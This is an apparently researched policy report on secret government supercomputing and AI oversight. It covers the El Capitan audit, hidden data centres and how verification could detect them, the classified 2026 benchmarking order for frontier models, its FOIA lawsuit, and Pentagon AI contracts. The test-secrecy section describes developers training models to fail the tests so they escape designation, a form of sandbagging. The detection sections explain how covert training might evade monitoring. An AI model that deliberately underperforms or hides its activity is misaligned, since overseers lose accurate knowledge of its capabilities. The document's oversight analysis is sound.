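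## Supercomputers hidden from public view since the 1990s

The laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons buy their computers far more openly than the National Security Agency bought Harvest or Trailblazer. The laboratories have depended on simulation since 1992, when the United States stopped exploding weapons to test them. The simulations are secret, but the government publishes the machines' budgets and speeds.

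One of these machines is El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, planned to spend $600 million on it. In November 2024 El Capitan ranked first in the TOP500, a public list of the fastest supercomputers, at 1.742 exaflops, or about 1.7 billion billion calculations a second.

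### The El Capitan audit

In a report on the 2019 spending bill, a congressional committee asked for a review of NNSA's computing programme. GAO published the review, *High-Performance Computing*, in April 2021, while NNSA was still buying the El Capitan supercomputer. The review examined how NNSA had compared El Capitan with the alternatives. GAO found that the comparison partly met its standard for being comprehensive and only minimally met its standards for being well documented, unbiased and credible.

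NNSA had decided to buy a supercomputer before it began comparing the options, and its selection criteria appeared to have been written for its preferred option. The contractor managing the purchase also carried out the comparison, although NNSA policy called for an independent body to do it. El Capitan may still have been the right choice, but NNSA could not use this analysis to show that it was.

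By August 2024, NNSA had clearly acted on one of GAO's three recommendations. That June, officials had produced a document linking the computer's technical requirements to the needs of the weapons programme. The other two recommendations, on following GAO's standards and using an independent body in future, were unresolved. NNSA said it would apply the standards only to "capital acquisition" projects, and it did not count most of a supercomputer purchase as one. GAO called this answer unresponsive. NNSA was already planning its next purchase, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reported in July that the agency would build two supercomputers at Los Alamos with HPE and NVIDIA.

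The audit therefore improved the records more than it improved how NNSA chooses its machines. But because the audit is public, anyone can ask whether an independent body compared the options for Los Alamos. This openness seems to do little harm. A rival learns roughly how large a simulation the laboratories can run, but not which weapons they are studying or what they have found.

### WindsorGreen

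The public learned of another computer, WindsorGreen, because someone left documents about it on a server with no password. New York University, the Defense Department and IBM were developing the machine together for codebreaking. According to The Intercept, an American security researcher found the documents in December 2016 while using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Hundreds of pages were on what looked like a backup drive at one of the university's mathematics institutes. The files disappeared from public view after he told the university.

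The documents date from 2005 to 2012. None was classified, but some carried warnings that only US government agencies were allowed to have them, and some jobs on the project required a top-secret clearance. WindsorGreen was to replace an earlier machine, WindsorBlue, and to use a redesigned chip built for one kind of task. The designers expected the new chip to have at least twice the performance of the old one in half the area, and hoped it would use half the power.

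The documents do not name the agency that would use WindsorGreen. One expert who read them for The Intercept assumed it was the NSA because the machine's purpose was so obvious. A British intelligence document supports that assumption by describing Cyclops, apparently an earlier machine in the series, as a joint NSA and IBM development.

It is also unclear whether anyone finished WindsorGreen. The project's estimates implied that it would not be ready before 2014, two years after the last document. The evidence for WindsorBlue is better, because the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet reported in 2014 that Norway's intelligence service had bought a system based on it.

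Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher who reviewed the files, guessed "wildly" that such a machine might make some kinds of encryption about 100 times weaker against an attacker who tries every key. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, so seven more digits multiply it by 128, which more than offsets a hundredfold gain in speed. Huang thought people using long keys and recent methods would be safe. Secrecy mattered more for targets with older encryption, who could have upgraded if they had known about the machine.

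### The quantum programme

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The Washington Post used them to report in January 2014 that the agency wanted to build a quantum computer that could break codes. Much internet encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. An ordinary computer would take far too long to do this, but a large enough quantum computer could in theory do it quickly.

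The Desk's *NSA seeks to build supercomputer to compromise web encryption*, which summarised the Post's report, put the budget of a programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets" at $79.7 million, only part of which was for quantum work. The documents show that the agency was paying for research, but not that it had a working machine. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, told the Post it was improbable that the NSA could be far ahead of the open world "without anyone knowing it". His inference is reasonable, since many researchers in the field publish their work, but it is not evidence from inside the programme.

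### China's unlisted machines

The TOP500 ranking depends on owners submitting their results on a standard test. China was once keen to submit, and its machines held first place from 2013 to 2017. By 2021, specialists outside the country were reporting that China had built two exascale computers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, but neither appeared in that November's ranking. An American computer, Frontier, became the first exascale machine on the list in 2022.

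Chinese scientists made some of their work public. In November 2021 a team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a new Sunway computer. Their paper described the machine and reported a speed of 1.2 exaflops. The result showed that the computer existed and was extremely fast, but it did not prove that the machine would have passed an exaflop on the TOP500 test, which requires more precise arithmetic than the team used.

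The usual explanation for the silence is American trade policy. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, and a high place in the ranking might have led to more restrictions. China may also have wanted to hide which chips it could make itself. Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders have little direct evidence to choose between them. In either case, publicity would have been riskier for China than for the American laboratories, which do not depend on a rival's export licences.

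### A one-gigawatt data centre

AI data centres are becoming much larger than any of these computers. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts (MW) of electricity. A government that wanted to run a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) centre in secret would have to hide more than 30 times that power use.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the demand of 100,000 Nvidia H100s at about 150 MW, including servers and network equipment, so a one-gigawatt site would run about 670,000 of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a lower figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips, which would give a million. Newer chips do more work but draw more power, so a modern site with the same power supply would have fewer.

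The ratio of chips to power in the estimate by Teague and colleagues matches that of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Colossus has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Nearly all its grid power comes through two substations of about 150 MW each. A one-gigawatt site would need seven substations of that size, unless it generated its own electricity. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, builders can speed up most parts of a large cluster more easily than its power supply.

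The site would be large too. A centre under construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates has a planned capacity of 100 MW, in 20 halls on 100,000 square metres. On the same design, a 1,000 MW site would need 200 halls and a square kilometre of land. A denser design, at the 2,000 square metres per 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, would need a fifth of that area.

The number of repair workers can be estimated from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 670,000 chips would have about 320 a day. If each took a technician two hours to fix, which is only an assumption, the site would need about 80 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Many interruptions need no repair by hand. A site this large might need few enough technicians to keep their work secret, but its builders would be much harder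 to hide.

| Requirement | Amount for one gigawatt | Where outsiders might see it | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Seven substations of 150 MW, or a power station | Images, permits, the utility's plans | How much of the capacity is in use |
| Chips | About 670,000 to 1 million H100s | Suppliers' sales and shipping records | Where the buyer put them |
| Buildings | 0.2 to 1 square kilometre, plus cooling equipment | Images, building permits | What the computers are doing |
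| Staff | Perhaps 80 repair workers a day, plus guards, managers and researchers | Job advertisements, local talk, researchers changing jobs | What the researchers are working on |

Of the staff on a secret programme, researchers may be the most likely to reveal it, because outsiders can notice when they stop publishing. Soviet physicists noticed when American names vanished from the journals. Such a disappearance would be a weaker clue now, because many researchers at AI companies already publish little.

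### What images and permits have revealed

Satellite images have already cast doubt on company claims about construction progress. Khazna, the company building the Ajman centre, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a satellite image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. What looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images suggest that it could not have met its original target of opening by the end of September 2025.

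xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image in October showed 12. Observers needed both the permits and the photographs to see that xAI had more turbines than its permits covered. A secret government project might not publish its permits, and could restrict flights over the site.

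Construction is the easiest stage to observe in satellite images, because the site changes from month to month as workers clear land, lay foundations and add roofs. After a centre opens, an image may show little more than parked cars. Satellite images are therefore less useful when a government puts its computers in an existing building that has enough power and cooling.

### How reliable is detection?

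Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, a hundredth the size of the imaginary site. They acknowledge that this limit comes from a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small centres are harder to identify because they use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and hotels. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sources that outside researchers lack.

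Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged a hypothetical 0.1% of a million ordinary buildings, investigators would have 1,000 false leads to check. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate, with 70% confidence, that there are only about 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists thinks images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI data centres, starts from news, permits and company documents and then checks images. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that it may overlook obscure sites and that many centres smaller than 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

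Once they have found a site, researchers can estimate its power use by counting and measuring its cooling equipment. The true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. For Colossus, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure of 300 MW.

Sales records have gaps as well. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That would be enough for the one-gigawatt site, although the untraced chips probably have many different owners.

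Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, almost enough to fill the imaginary data centre. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group which proposes that the United States and China regulate AI jointly and share information about where their chips are. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the proposal, the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, which could use some 450 MW. The estimate assumes cooperation that does not yet exist, so it is of little use for judging what a journalist or a legislator could find alone.

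All these figures are less reliable if the builder is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining images with inspections and records from the suppliers of other specialised parts, but expect these methods to work less well against well-guarded sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden.

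Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or disguised as a factory. Technicians could not easily reach the cables and connectors, which need constant attention, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cable. A one-gigawatt centre would be a much bigger project than the 150 to 200 MW site they studied. A government could probably keep a site of that size off official maps, but another government with good satellites would probably notice the construction.

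### Hiding the training instead of the building

A government could avoid most of these problems by using a publicly known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images may show that the computers are running, because a busy centre stays at a fairly steady temperature, but they cannot show which program is running.

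Teague and colleagues treat 100,000 H100s as enough to train a frontier model. That is about 15% of the chips in the one-gigawatt example. The operator could assign them to a secret model and cut back other work by the same amount, without changing the buildings or the electricity bill. The weapons laboratories already run classified calculations on computers whose speed and location are public. Some laboratory machines also serve the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme, so outsiders cannot tell from a machine's name what it is being used for.

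To learn what a centre is training, an outsider needs information from inside it. War on the Rocks suggests that an international agreement could require data centres to hand over logs of their computer use, or to install hardware that provides cryptographic evidence of that use. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. These checks are far more intrusive than a satellite photograph, and governments have refused intrusive checks before. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because verifying a ban on them would have required such checks.

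An inspector general with the right clearance could request the logs of a government computer without a treaty. For the largest sites, the inspector could start with a list of data centres from public records and ask what each agency was running there.

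## The classified tests of commercial AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government set up secret tests of how well commercial AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Private companies fund and advertise these models, and the government hides how it judges them, whereas in most of the earlier cases a government hid a technology it was funding.

A model that finds forgotten flaws in important software can help the owners repair them or help a criminal break in. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners before a wider release so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a similar arrangement, in which the government gets access before the other partners.

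Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a draft from May, which gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

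### The order of 2 June

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a secret set of tests, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

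- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security share the job of setting this up, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides on coverage. In the order, "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. The director must consult several officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, but does not need their agreement. The order provides no appeal, and under section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government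 in court.

In the text, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A company that gives its partners a model one month before the public release might therefore show it to the government two months before that release.

Section 3 also bars reading the order as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can refuse to take part and still release its model. Lawyers nevertheless told clients to take the scheme seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but backed by significant institutions. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules,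 and said the framework could become a basis for stronger federal oversight.

The advice was sensible, though law firms earn money by helping clients prepare. The government is a large customer for AI, and Trump had tried to blacklist Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A company that had watched that dispute might not feel free to refuse.

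### One model's path through the tests

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, is finishing a model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The table shows how Heron would go through the order's steps if Larkfield took part and officials revealed no more than the order requires.

| Step | What Larkfield can see | What Congress can see | What the public can see |
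|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield asks whether Heron is covered | The framework, if officials share it | Nothing, unless someone tells it | Nothing, unless Larkfield announces the request |
| The government runs the classified tests | An assessment of Heron, if officials think sharing it appropriate | Nothing automatically; a committee could ask for a classified briefing | Nothing |
| The NSA director decides that Heron is covered | The decision, but not necessarily the reasons | No automatic notice | Nothing, unless someone announces it |
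| The government has access from as early as 30 January | The terms it agreed with the government | The terms, if officials hand them over | Nothing |
| Larkfield and the government choose the partners | The names of Heron's partners | The names, if officials hand them over | Nothing, unless a partner speaks |
| Larkfield releases Heron | Its own product and sales | The same as the public | The model, but no official test result |

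If Larkfield thinks the result is wrong, it can complain to the officials who produced it, but the company may not be able to say what is wrong because the tasks and the threshold are classified.

Congress sees little of the tests because the order does not require anyone to report to Congress about them. By contrast, the Pentagon must notify four committees before it starts a new special access programme. The intelligence committees can question the NSA in private and may already have done so.

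During the period of government access, the NSA might want to use a model that is good at hacking for its own work, which includes breaking into foreign communications. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a developer's model but does not specify them. The framework would be the place to look for them. Their exact wording matters because, under SHAMROCK, an approval from the 1940s came to cover computer searches that no one had foreseen.

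### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with the industry the next day, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies most affected, had reviewed a draft.

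According to TechRadar, a White House spokesperson replied that officials would not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was not secret. That is not a reason to withhold this document, even though many government papers that are not secret also go unpublished.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarised details that three sources had leaked to Axios. The framework covers only closed models, which companies run on their own systems and don't let anyone download. The models under review are kept in secure environments, and the company's own employees face limits on using them during the 30 days. The Blaze also describes the framework as classified, which contradicts Constantin, so its summary calls for some caution.

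If the framework leaves out open models, it has a large gap. Once a developer publishes an open model, anyone can keep a copy and try to remove its safeguards, and no one can recall it, so an early test would be at least as useful for an open model as for a closed one.

By 10 September the White House still had not said when it might publish the framework. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center said people had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law.

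### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group filed in federal court in Washington and complained of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The defendants were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group wanted the unclassified records by 30 September.

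In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out Protect Democracy's case, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without any legal authority. This overstates what the order does, since it bars compulsory licensing. Officials hardly need a new statute to examine a model that a company offers them.

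The argument would be stronger if companies could not really refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian account of the complaint, mentions an alleged private agreement in which OpenAI limited its most advanced models to partners selected by the government. The framework might help settle whether such arrangements are voluntary.

The government answered quickly at first, and in mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were part of the discussion.

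On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE. The same executive order required GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for the four defendants. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The letter came with an index that describes each record, and a small news site set out its contents in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

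- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to receive a covered model early. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The index is more informative than the blacked-out pages. The first message predates the final framework by five weeks, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. They also appear to have already been treating at least one model as covered. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists that the companies had sent to the government.

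The government refused to release the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. In August, however, the White House had treated the same framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or part of it may have been classified all along. The letter says that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", but Bot Mutiny's account does not explain the discrepancy.

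The government also claimed an exemption that protects internal advice and legal consultations. The exemption fits the draft order of 24 May fairly well, but it fits the final framework less well because officials had finished deliberating by then and had written it for companies outside the government to follow.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The judge can read the pages in private and order the government to release some or all of them.

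### Which parts need to be secret?

A classified test of a commercial AI model has tasks, a threshold and a result, and each carries different risks. In its brief public defence, the administration has argued that some aspects of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A developer that knew them could train its model on the answers, and a high score would no longer measure skill. The developer could also train the model to fail those particular tasks and so avoid designation, while leaving it just as good at breaking into other systems. Some tasks may use unfixed software flaws known to the NSA, and publishing those would help attackers directly.

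A test's threshold is less useful to an attacker than its tasks. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the NSA designates any model that solves at least 40. Knowing only the threshold would teach an attacker little about hacking. A developer might find it more useful, because the company could submit weaker and weaker versions of a model until one scored 39. To prevent this, the government could limit repeat attempts or test the version the company finally releases.

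Secrecy about the threshold can hurt an honest developer. If Heron has a 38% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, independently of the others, its expected score is 38, just below the threshold of 40, but it would still reach the threshold by luck in about 38% of test runs. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 400, the chance would fall to about 10%. A developer who learns only that its model is "covered" cannot tell whether the result was clear or lucky. If it knew the number of tasks and the margin, it could ask for a second run.

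Publishing the result itself could help thieves, since it would identify models worth stealing. But companies often announce such abilities themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The government could also wait until a model is on sale before disclosing whether it was covered. Outsiders could then compare the government's judgments with what the models later did.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TecnoAndroid's account of the complaint points out that the public had no way to learn afterwards whether the government had skipped a review, left one unfinished or used outdated tests. It also says the definition of a covered model matters because dangerous models will escape review if it is too narrow, and agencies that have already lost staff will have more models than they can examine properly if it is too broad.

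Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. A company that waited the full 30 days could not find out whether a rival had waited only three. The complaint warns that officials could hurry through models from companies the White House likes. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. The sources contain no evidence that officials have favoured anyone in the tests.

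The case for keeping the framework secret is the weakest, at least if it contains what the order asked for. How long the government keeps a model, what it may do with it and how it chooses partners are ordinary administrative rules. Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners but withhold the partners' names, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show spies where to look.

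An inspector general, or cleared scientists from another agency, could independently rerun some of the tests and report publicly on whether the scoring was consistent, while keeping the tasks secret. The order does not require this, and instead has the NSA director consult other officials of the same administration, most of whom also helped design the scheme.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Five days earlier he had ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, leads the force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;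 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relied partly on Reuters, it has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. Its report is due on 1 February 2027, if the 120 days are counted from the announcement. The force will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

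These accounts describe the force as coordinating and advising. They mention no power to stop a model's release, change the NSA's tests or make a company hand over information, though the force's leaders keep the powers of their own offices. Trump also said the force would handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Those groups cannot read the framework, which limits what they can discuss with the government.

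The force is not an independent check on the tests. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. The force answers to the White House, and the June order also required the officials who designed the framework to consult Wiles, through the National Cyber Director. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he will treat delay as a danger in itself. It is also unclear whether the public will see the report.

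### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The Los Angeles Times' *'Lawyer up': Democrats seize Congress, plot ways to rein in Trump* (2026) described their plans for subpoenas and hearings, although the party's leaders put the cost of living first. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and control their agendas.

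National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings on model testing and safety incidents early in the year. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, and independent audits before release. Under her plan, people outside the NSA would set the standards and do the audits. The plan would need a law, which Trump could veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats have 56 seats.

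It is unclear which committee would take charge, because the tests involve the NSA, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, and several committees could claim a part. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses, the form Congress chose for atomic energy in 1946. On 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea.

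House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to investigate what causes AI failures through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it.

A congressional committee can ask for the framework without a new law. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not allow officials to withhold records from Congress, and cleared members and staff can read classified ones. The administration could still claim that the President's communications are privileged and fight a subpoena in court. That case might take longer than the 120 days Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force.

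## Military and Energy Department AI programmes in 2025 and 2026

The National Security Agency tests commercial AI models before their release, but other parts of the government already use such models in secret work. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, runs several on its classified networks, and the Energy Department is applying AI to nuclear weapons. Both departments announce these programmes but withhold much of what the models do. The Pentagon also withholds most of the terms on which companies supply them.

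### Which companies are on classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said relying on a single model had been a mistake, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

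On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

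The Pentagon has described the purpose only in general terms, such as helping troops make decisions in "complex operational environments". Press reports are more specific; The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, for example, mentions models analysing targets in Iran. The Pentagon cited the 1.3 million employees who had used its AI tools in five months as a sign of success, but usage is weak evidence that the tools work. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, though the official was comparing it with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform.

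### Training models on classified data

In March 2026 a defence official described a plan to train military versions of commercial models on classified data. This would go further than having a model summarise a secret document, such as a surveillance report, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to The Decoder, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, officials would bring a copy of a model and the data together in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

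Training a model on secret data would make the need-to-know rule harder to apply, because a model trained on ten secret projects might reveal details of one to a user cleared only for another. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of users, but even five compartments allow 31 combinations of access. One copy for each compartment would be simpler, but no copy could connect facts from two compartments, and finding such connections is a large part of what an intelligence agency would want from a model.

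Auditors can find out who opened a secret file, and an agency can delete a file it should never have had, but it is much harder to tell what a model has retained from a file or to remove that information. If the training data included messages that an agency had collected unlawfully, deleting them would not undo the training.

### What the contracts reveal

The best public evidence on the Pentagon's terms comes from more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, as well as later changes to them. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements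 provide for data to pass in both directions, so the companies were doing more than selling finished software.

A clause in document "P00003", which expands OpenAI's agreement, caused a dispute. It refers to "OpenAI Mission Models" that are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, such as those for help planning air strikes, so a military customer has a reason to want fewer refusals. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. The clause is vaguer than that, since it gives no figure for the refusal rate and does not list the requests that the models should accept.

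OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the clause came from a draft and is not in the final contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing in the papers was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon may still be right, because an office that handles hundreds of pages can release the wrong one. But the contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 for classified networks has a section under the same heading with all of its text redacted, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the clause, if anything did.

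Members of Congress knew little more. Warren wrote on 6 July that, despite an earlier request, the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the new contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether their terms differed, whether the Pentagon had offered any company limits that it had refused to Anthropic, and whether the military used AI to select targets or analyse bulk data about Americans. She mainly wanted to know how the Pentagon was allowed to use what it had bought, whereas Representative Albert Engel had wanted to know in 1945 what the Army was paying for. Warren sits on the Armed Services Committee, but a letter from one senator does not compel anyone to answer.

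Testing is another gap. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have committed more plainly to working with the four companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights. A customer with the weights can run and modify a model on its own computers without the company's help.

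### Anthropic's two limits

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

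Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical reasons in emails to Michael. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

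The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

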